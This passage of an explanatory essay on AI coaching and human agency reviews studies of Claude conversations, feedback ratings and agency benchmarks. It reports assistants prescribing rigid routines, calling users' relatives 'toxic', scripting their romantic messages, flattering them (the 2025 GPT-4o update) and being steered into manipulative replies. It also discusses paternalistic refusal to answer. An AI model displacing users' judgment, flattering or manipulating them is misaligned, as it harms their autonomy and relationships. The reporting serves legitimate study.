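Sharma and colleagues used a model to group these conversations by similarity and summarise each group. They noticed that the summaries did not always match the conversations, so the patterns are better evidence of what kinds of exchange occur than of exactly what happens in them.

One group closely resembles feedback on daily life. Its users asked questions such as "is this okay" about spending, gaming, social media, dating and self-improvement. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do and prescribed rigid routines, without asking what they thought worthwhile. According to the summary, users often adopted Claude's language and commitments as their own standards without reasoning about them independently. This could be an early stage of value capture, but someone who tells an assistant "I'll do it" may soon forget the commitment.

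Other users asked permission for ordinary acts, including eating and sleeping. Some called Claude "Master" and said it knew better than they did. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 3,900 conversations are severe cases of treating the AI as an authority. However, this rate is too high because the classifier also flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master".

Claude most often put users' value judgments at risk by judging other people's character. It called partners, parents and colleagues "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In conversations about family, users asked questions such as "do I owe her", and Claude told some of them that they owed their relatives nothing. Many then made major decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact. If the runner accepted such a verdict about their sister, they would have no reason left to phone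 her on Sunday. But some of these relatives may have been abusive, and those users may have needed to hear it.

The evidence of harm is clearest for messages that Claude wrote. Some users consulted Claude before nearly every text to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, then often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is a loss of psychological ownership, as with the AI-written goals that Chi and colleagues studied. But many of these messages led to rejection or a worse argument, so people may have disowned them because they failed.

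Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. They found no clear cases of distorted value judgments, but this is only weak evidence that there were none. The method depended on users recognising the change and mentioning it in the same conversation, and someone who had sincerely taken on Claude's values would have no regret to mention.

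The study also didn't measure motivation. Its transcripts can't show whether a user who asked for permission to rest had come to enjoy exercise less or had never enjoyed it.

### Deference and disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children defer to their parents, and some adults freely enter relationships in which another person has authority over them. The researchers consider deference disempowering only if it leads to distorted beliefs, value judgments that aren't the person's own, or actions that go against their values. They take a similar view of lost skills. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to live by their values.

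On this account, a runner may lose nothing by letting an assistant plan every training session, if they want to get fitter and would rather not do the planning. But they could lose a great deal if they let it decide even once whether their sister deserves a call, and its answer conflicts with what they care about.

The classifiers can't reliably distinguish handing over a decision from losing one's own reasons for acting, because they lack information about what the user values. If someone asks "what should I do" several times about important decisions and gets specific instructions, the conversation can count as a moderate case of action distortion even when the advice suits them perfectly. The rates of moderate cases are therefore closer to measuring how often people hand over decisions than how often they lose their own reasons. To separate the two, researchers would also have to take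 a position on what makes a value someone's own, which philosophers dispute.

### Why users rate these conversations highly

Users of Claude.ai can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which also shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 rated conversations. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

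The researchers see two possible explanations for the ratings. One is that people's immediate reactions are a poor guide to what is good for them. Developers often train assistants on human preferences, so training on short-term approval could reward an assistant for displacing its users' judgment. The flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred an approving AI, lend this explanation some support. The other is that people often want someone else to decide, and the ratings reflect that lasting wish.

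Sharma and colleagues tested part of the first reading on a preference model, a system that scores possible replies during training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations that invited an AI to take over the user's judgment, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest changed the share of disempowering replies only slightly. This suggests that training with that model would neither strongly encourage displacement nor reliably prevent it. However, the AI grader that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

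A simpler explanation for the high ratings is that people who bring a painful family problem to an assistant may be grateful for its patience. They might have been just as grateful for a reply that helped them decide for themselves, but Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of such replies.

Approval fell below average when a conversation showed signs that someone's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. This seems to be only weak support for the first reading. It suggests that people change their minds once they see the consequences, but the signs the classifiers were used to detect included expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to rate it well. A better test would be to ask the same people weeks later, when they should still be content if they wanted to defer, but less content if they were responding to short-term appeal.

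### The rise during 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not check whether the same happened in ordinary conversations, because Anthropic keeps those for only a limited time.

The cause of the rise is unclear. Users discussed more personal topics as the year went on, but the rate also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though the rise was gradual and took months. People may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant.

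The rise could be a side effect of better models. If Claude makes fewer simple mistakes, people have less reason to complain about them, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common than before. All of this also concerns one company's assistant, and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ considerably between products because the models behave differently and attract different users.

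### Use of AI for health and reactions to AI coaches

Anthropic stresses that the users in its study actively sought Claude's judgments. A wearable coach also comments when nobody has asked, so the study offers little evidence of how people respond to such a coach. Many people already have the hardware for one. According to Rock Health's *What's your score?*, an investor's report on a December 2025 survey of 8,000 American adults, 46% owned a wearable, up from 13% in 2015. Among owners, 83% wore it at least five days a week, and 47% had used one for three years or more. Rock Health warns that constant scoring can cause anxiety or false reassurance, but gives no figures for either effect or for the use of AI coaches.

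The figures for chatbots are better. Rock Health's *One in three consumers is using AI for health questions* reports that the share of American adults who used chatbots for this doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. HLTH's *Rock Health Survey Highlights Surge in AI Health Use* (2026) adds that 64% of these people, or about a fifth of all adults, used AI tools at least weekly. Nearly three-quarters turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all users find the health information helpful. Like a thumbs up, this measures what users think of the answer, not whether their reasons for looking after themselves have changed.

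Evidence on how people react to Google's Health Coach comes mostly from the press, which tends to quote annoyed users. TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'* takes its title from a complaint about unrequested feedback. In August 2026, Google began letting subscribers hide the coach's comments from the app's daily summary. Three months later, *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (Persaud, 2026) explained how to turn the coach off.

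In *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, Bhatia (2026) found the app much improved but objected that its AI remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data. Stinson reports that an October update addressed problems with the coach's memory and customisation, and that some users consider the coach only a minor flaw.

The strangest complaint appears in *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026), where the suggestion was apparently meant to make the owner fitter. A coach that treats a dog as an obstacle to exercise puts a metric ahead of something the person loves, as in Nguyen's story of the Fitbits and the opera, but in this case the owner noticed and objected.

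People who find a coach's comments inane are unlikely to adopt its standards, although the comments could still feel like pressure and make exercise less enjoyable. People who find the coach helpful are more likely to experience value capture, but they have no reason to complain and are largely missing from these press reports.

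## Which assistant behaviours support a person's own reasons

People who find a coach's comments inane can turn them off, but they then lose any help the coach might have given. The coach could instead inform people without pressing them, ask for their reasons before judging, explain its suggestions, offer real choices, let people write their own goals, wait until someone asks for a comment, or comment less as time goes on. Experiments support informing without pressing fairly well. The case for the other behaviours rests more on theory, single-session studies and conflicting results.

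### Informing without pressure

The best evidence for any of these behaviours is a meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues, which found that informational and controlling praise had opposite effects, though people rather than software gave the praise. This suggests that a coach can tell the runner that they held an even pace, but shouldn't add "as you should" or a new target for Thursday.

Feedback can do harm even without pressure. In Etkin's experiments, a count alone reduced people's enjoyment, so even a polite coach could do the same if it displays a number all day.

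A less exact display might help. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes design principles for AI journaling tools, cites research in which ambiguous charts encouraged people to draw their own conclusions. An AI coach could show a runner last night's sleep as a band of colour instead of 71 out of 100. The runner would then have to ask themselves how rested they feel, although this doesn't show that they would enjoy anything more.

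### Asking for reasons and giving them

A watch can detect that someone didn't run on Tuesday, but not whether they were injured, lazy or had other plans. If the assistant asks why before judging, it can use the runner's standard instead of its own. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) recommends this approach in general, with assistants asking open questions, as Socrates did, so that people still form their own judgments.

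That argument is philosophical, and the trials of AI coaches give it mixed support. The career coach Leon did not reduce people's self-concordance, but the goal-setting chatbot that asked for missing details seemed to weaken its users' intention to act. Perhaps it matters whether a coach asks what people want or how and when they will do it, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to show this.

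The assistant's wording probably matters too. "Why didn't you run?" implies that the runner owes the assistant an explanation. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that this question will feel more like pressure than "Did you still want to run this week?", which doesn't imply that.

Assistants can also give reasons. Alberts argues in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies* that people should be able to understand the rationale behind a recommendation and choose how and when to act on it. Unlike a bare instruction, a rationale gives the runner something to accept or reject. If Bénabou and Tirole are right, a rationale could also prevent a discouraging inference. A runner who reads "everyone gets this reminder on Sundays" has no reason to think the assistant has detected a weakness in them.

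The experiments with AI offer only indirect evidence about which assistant behaviours support a person's own reasons. Abel and colleagues found that describing the AI judge's standards to volunteers helped little, but the description only explained how the AI would judge their messages and didn't tell them why the task was worth doing.

A rationale can also do harm if it brings in a value the person never mentioned. An assistant that says "You said you wanted to stay close to her" is repeating the runner's own reason for the call. If it instead says every week that "People with strong family ties live longer", the runner may start to think of the call as a health measure.

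### Offering choices and leaving the goal to the person

The earlier studies of blood donors and of children eating vegetables suggest that choice protects motivation. In both, people chose something about the activity itself. Choosing an app's features may matter less.

In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) tested choices of the second kind with 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Everyone stated a goal, picked up to three features and answered three questions about their motivation, interests and life. One group then got a plain, ready-made tracker. For the other four groups, an AI model built an app on the spot. One of these groups got an app that drew on their answers, another could ask for up to three revisions, a third had both, and the fourth had neither.

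None of the AI-built apps did detectably better than the plain tracker on the outcomes the researchers chose in advance, which included sense of choice, satisfaction and intention to act. The chance to revise made no detectable difference either. People who revised more were less satisfied, but they may have revised more because they disliked the app.

In a more exploratory comparison among the AI-built apps, people felt more ownership of an app that drew on their answers than of one that didn't (*d* = 0.42, 95% CI 0.06 to 0.77). This result is a weak basis for design, because the group that got both personalisation and revisions showed no such gain. The study also ended after one session, so we can't tell from it whether anyone walked more.

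The experiment by Chi and colleagues provides stronger evidence for letting people write their own goals. But Ahmed and colleagues cite findings that people perform about equally well on goals they set and goals someone assigns, provided the goals are equally hard. They add that people who set their own goals may choose easier ones. An assistant could leave the wording to the runner and ask only whether the target is as hard as they want.

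### Waiting to be asked and stepping back

Kim and colleagues cite two studies of journaling with AI. In one, users often found unsolicited AI prompts intrusive. In the other, people kept a stronger sense of authorship when suggestions came after they had written than when suggestions came while they were writing. By analogy, an AI running coach should comment after a run, if at all. But a journal is unusually private, and neither result concerns how much people wanted to write the next day.

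An assistant that waits to be asked can't remind people of things they forget, because they won't ask about them. Speaking up can also be better for interest than silence, since spoken praise seems to have prevented a loss of interest among the students Deci studied.

An assistant can also start with frequent feedback and gradually reduce it. Teachers call this kind of temporary support scaffolding. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical Activity Support* (2026) distinguishes support that persists, support that fades and support that designers deliberately leave out. It treats these as design options and doesn't test which works best.

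Most designers seem to have tried to make people enjoy using an app, rather than help them internalise a reason for the behaviour it promotes. Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff (2024) reviewed 15 papers that used self-determination theory to support behaviour change. According to Alberts, this was the aim in 11 of them. A language app that awards gold stars, for example, makes the app more enjoyable. It would help learners internalise a reason to learn if it gradually introduced them to films, books and communities in the new language, until they had reasons to speak it that didn't depend on the app.

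On this view, falling use can be a sign of success. A runner might open the app less because they now know how to train, or because they have given up running. Usage would fall in either case, so the company would need to find out why.

Alberts recognises that companies earn money from engagement, and suggests paid subscriptions with a "graduation" phase as one solution. Subscriptions remove the need to sell advertisements, but a runner who graduates may cancel. None of the AI trials described earlier reduced feedback gradually and then applied the withdrawal test, so the case for fading feedback rests on theory and teaching experience.

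### A skipped run and a forgotten call

Suppose the runner planned three runs last week, skipped Tuesday's, and then forgot to call their sister on Sunday. The assistant could respond on Monday morning in any of these ways.

| Kind of reply | What the runner sees |
|---|---|
| Score | "Last week: 64 out of 100. Runs: 2 of 3. Calls: 0 of 1." |
| Praise and blame | "Two strong runs last week, but you should have called your sister." |
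| Question | "You didn't run on Tuesday or call your sister on Sunday. Would you still like to do either?" |
| Silence | No message |

The score contains no reprimand, but it shows the runner that they fell short. Studies of partial rewards suggest that learning this can reduce interest in an enjoyable activity, even without a prize at stake. The runner may still run more often for a while to restore their self-esteem, and an activity log would then show an improvement.

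The main risk for the call is that its points are added to those for runs. An extra run can then make up for a missed call, which is not how the runner thinks about their sister. On Nguyen's account, people may come to treat the two as interchangeable, but there is no experimental evidence on whether they do.

The praise for the two runs should help if the runner takes it as information, but less if the assistant repeats the same words every Monday. The blame may well work in the short term, judging by how people responded to disapproval in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The runner might call that evening, but partly out of guilt. Those experiments don't show whether guilt would be the main reason for calling after a year of such messages.

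In theory, the question works well because it mentions both lapses without grading them and lets the runner decide whether they matter. There is little direct evidence for this, because no trial has compared this sort of question with a score or a reprimand over months. By the tenth Monday, the runner may also take "Would you still like to?" to mean that they should.

If the assistant says nothing, it adds no pressure and gives the runner no inducement to remember. Its silence may even encourage them if they know that it usually prompts people who are struggling. But silence does not help the sister, and the watch is still recording. The older experiments with cameras suggest that observation alone can reduce interest.

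The two lapses need different responses. The runner may have skipped the run on purpose, in which case there is nothing to correct. But they forgot the call, which they still wanted to make. A reminder at six on Sunday, which the runner had set up in their own words, would have helped more than any comment on Monday.

### Nudges and boosts

That reminder is close to what behavioural scientists call a nudge. Koralus defines nudges, roughly, as interventions that change what people do without changing the options open to them. An employer that enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out nudges them to save. An assistant would nudge the runner if it put a Sunday call in their calendar and left them to delete it.

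A boost is meant to improve a person's own ability to decide. *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* (Friedland, Balkin and Myrseth, 2024) describes boosts as a long-term exercise in reflection, and gives the golden rule as an example of a rule of thumb people can learn. With a boost, the runner might learn to ask on Sunday evenings, "Whom would I be sorry not to have spoken to this week?", and could keep asking it after selling the watch.

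Friedland and colleagues argue that steady nudging can weaken ethical reflection. They claim that nudges tend to work through fast, reactive thinking, often using small rewards, social pressure or emotion, and that this shifts people's attention from the reason for acting to the reward. A worker whose software nudges them towards five-star ratings may start to pursue the ratings, and mislead customers to get them. The worker also gets less practice at asking why good service matters, and so becomes less able to do so.

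One recommendation is to add "speed bumps" that make people stop and think. For example, a messaging app might suggest that someone pause before answering a hostile message, or show them a picture of a person typing in a rage. When an AI flags an offensive phrase, people can rewrite it in their own words instead of accepting the suggested replacement.

The first half of the argument has some support because it resembles the research on rewards. The second half, about declining ability, is less well supported because the article reports no experiment that measured people's ethical reflection before and after a period of nudging. The argument also fits some nudges better than others. A badge for calling a sister adds a new reason to call, which could displace the old one. It is harder to see how a calendar entry would do this, since it adds no new reason, although the runner might stop remembering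 the call without it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, answers such worries by arguing that nudges are unavoidable, because every choice is presented in some way and the presentation influences people. He accepts that some nudges are wrong, for instance if they are manipulative or serve illicit ends, but argues that many can be defended on grounds that include autonomy.

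Koralus thinks this overstates how easily people's choices can be steered. Many equivalent ways of presenting a choice lead to about the same result, and some framing effects shrink as people gain experience. He also cites an analysis by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), which found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias. He worries that AI could apply such techniques to everyone, all the time, and so shape people's priorities in what he calls an "autocomplete for life".

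These two points are in tension. If ordinary nudges hardly work, constant repetition or personal data would have to make AI nudges much stronger for them to be dangerous. That is possible, but the weak record of ordinary nudges is not evidence that it happens.

Sunstein is right that defaults are hard to avoid, and this matters for assistants. A company has to decide whether the nightly review is on or off for people who never open the settings, unless it makes everyone choose at the start, which is also a small imposition.

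### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic explains some of the thinking behind it in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She says that people dislike manipulation and like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic". On flattery, she says that telling someone a hard truth can be a way of caring for them, provided it isn't harsh. In the runner's case, this would allow an assistant to comment honestly on the forgotten call, but not to keep trying to improve the runner.

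OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which combines hard rules that nobody can override with defaults that users and developers can change (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Avoiding flattery is one of the defaults. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* (2025) that the defaults will not suit all users and contexts.

Two parts of the 2026 explanation bear directly on unrequested judgment. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that first insists on an ethical justification counts as a violation. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company still has to decide which time is beneficial, and a worried runner who checks in ten times a day might sincerely describe all of that time as beneficial.

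Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged this. In its explanation, OpenAI referred to changes meant to make better use of user feedback. The company has since released its own compliance tests and reports broad improvement over time.

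The Model Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product. A company that builds a running coach adds its own instructions, memory and notifications. Built In reports that most chatbots tested with HumaneBench behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into manipulative replies. A running coach could therefore put heavy pressure on its users even if the underlying model would not do so by default.

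### How models score on tests of agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. The researchers used an AI model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, then sent them to 25 models. Another AI model marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

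| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with a conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
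| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The value manipulation test is the most relevant to whose reasons an assistant serves. An imaginary user might care deeply about palindromes and have to choose between an option that fits this value and one that pays more. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test, averaging 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary values, since a model that argues with someone about palindromes might readily accept that a runner prefers hills to a fast time.

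When users asked assistants to make a major decision for them, the assistants typically expressed hesitation but still recommended something. Developers' scores here ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic to 17.8% for xAI. Newer models were not consistently better. Several of the latest asked many more clarifying questions than their predecessors, but Anthropic's scores for social boundaries fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4.

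In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, published in October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues reported results for ten more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An AI model played a user for up to six turns, often pressing for help that would not benefit the user, and another model judged the conversation. On agency and purpose, the assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 43.9%.

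The longer conversations revealed a problem that would not appear in single replies. In one, an assistant gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down. Someone who keeps asking an AI for permission may get a verdict in the same way.

These percentages can't be compared with those from HumanAgencyBench, because the tests and scoring differ. They also don't show how often assistants behave badly in ordinary use. Experts judged that 71% of a sample of the ImpactBench conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, although the majority view of outside experts matched its verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

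People also disagree about what supports agency. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate replies, the raters agreed with one another only weakly. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that agreement among its experts varied widely, and cautions that a model can pass a test of agency support without making anyone more autonomous. For now, these scores measure only whether assistants follow the recommended behaviours, so evidence that those behaviours work has to come from elsewhere.

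### People who want a firmer coach

Some people want a coach that holds them to their commitments. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, 53% of participants chose reminders, making them the most popular feature. If a runner asks for blunt criticism, an assistant that insists on gentle questions would override the runner's own choice. OpenAI's rules allow blunt criticism on request, since a model should generally comply if a user asks it to "roast" them.

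People who choose to be pressured may still feel the effects, as Etkin's willing pedometer users did. Someone who hires a strict coach may decide that finishing a marathon is worth a few months of less enjoyable running, which is reasonable if they understand the trade-off.

Clarifying questions can also become tiresome, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. An assistant can ask fewer questions by remembering the answers. If the runner has said that they rest whenever their knee hurts, the assistant doesn't need to ask about every missed Tuesday, though it should still check occasionally because the runner's reasons may change.

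A more serious complaint is that withholding a clear answer can be paternalistic. HumanAgencyBench deducts points when a model makes an important decision for a user, even though the user has asked it to and explained why. An exhausted person who asks which job to take may have thought about it for weeks. Refusing to answer treats them as unable to weigh advice, though people weigh advice from friends all the time.

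The refusal is also unnecessary, because an assistant can give a definite answer and show which value it depends on: "If time with your family matters most, as you said, take the job nearer home." The person can then reject the answer by rejecting the premise. This protects their reasons better than a vague reply, which may leave them guessing at the assistant's view. It works less well for someone who doesn't know what matters most to them, because they may adopt whichever value the assistant mentions first.

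Finally, feedback can help people act on values they already hold. Someone who keeps forgetting to call their sister, for example, isn't living by their own reasons, and a reminder could help. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical Activity Support* notes that nearly half of people with a strong intention to be active don't act on it. Many of them presumably need a well-timed prompt more than they need protection from one.

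This objection seems right, and it suggests letting people set limits on feedback instead of giving everyone the same gentle assistant. The runner could ask for a reminder to call on Sundays, rule out any comment on how the call went, allow one blunt summary of their running each week, and have the arrangement lapse at the end of March unless they renew it. Letting it lapse would serve as a withdrawal test, since the runner would find out whether they still run and call without the prompts.

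Such limits have weaknesses. Many people never change their settings, so the company's defaults will still determine what most of them hear. People who want firmness may also switch it off on the evening they wanted it for. Delaying any change by a day would be one compromise, but the delay is itself a form of pressure and should not apply to someone who wants to stop the comments altogether.

If an assistant limits its comments but keeps recording, the recording alone may reduce a person's interest in the activity. A runner who wants an evening to themselves therefore needs to be able to turn off the watch's recording as well as its comments.
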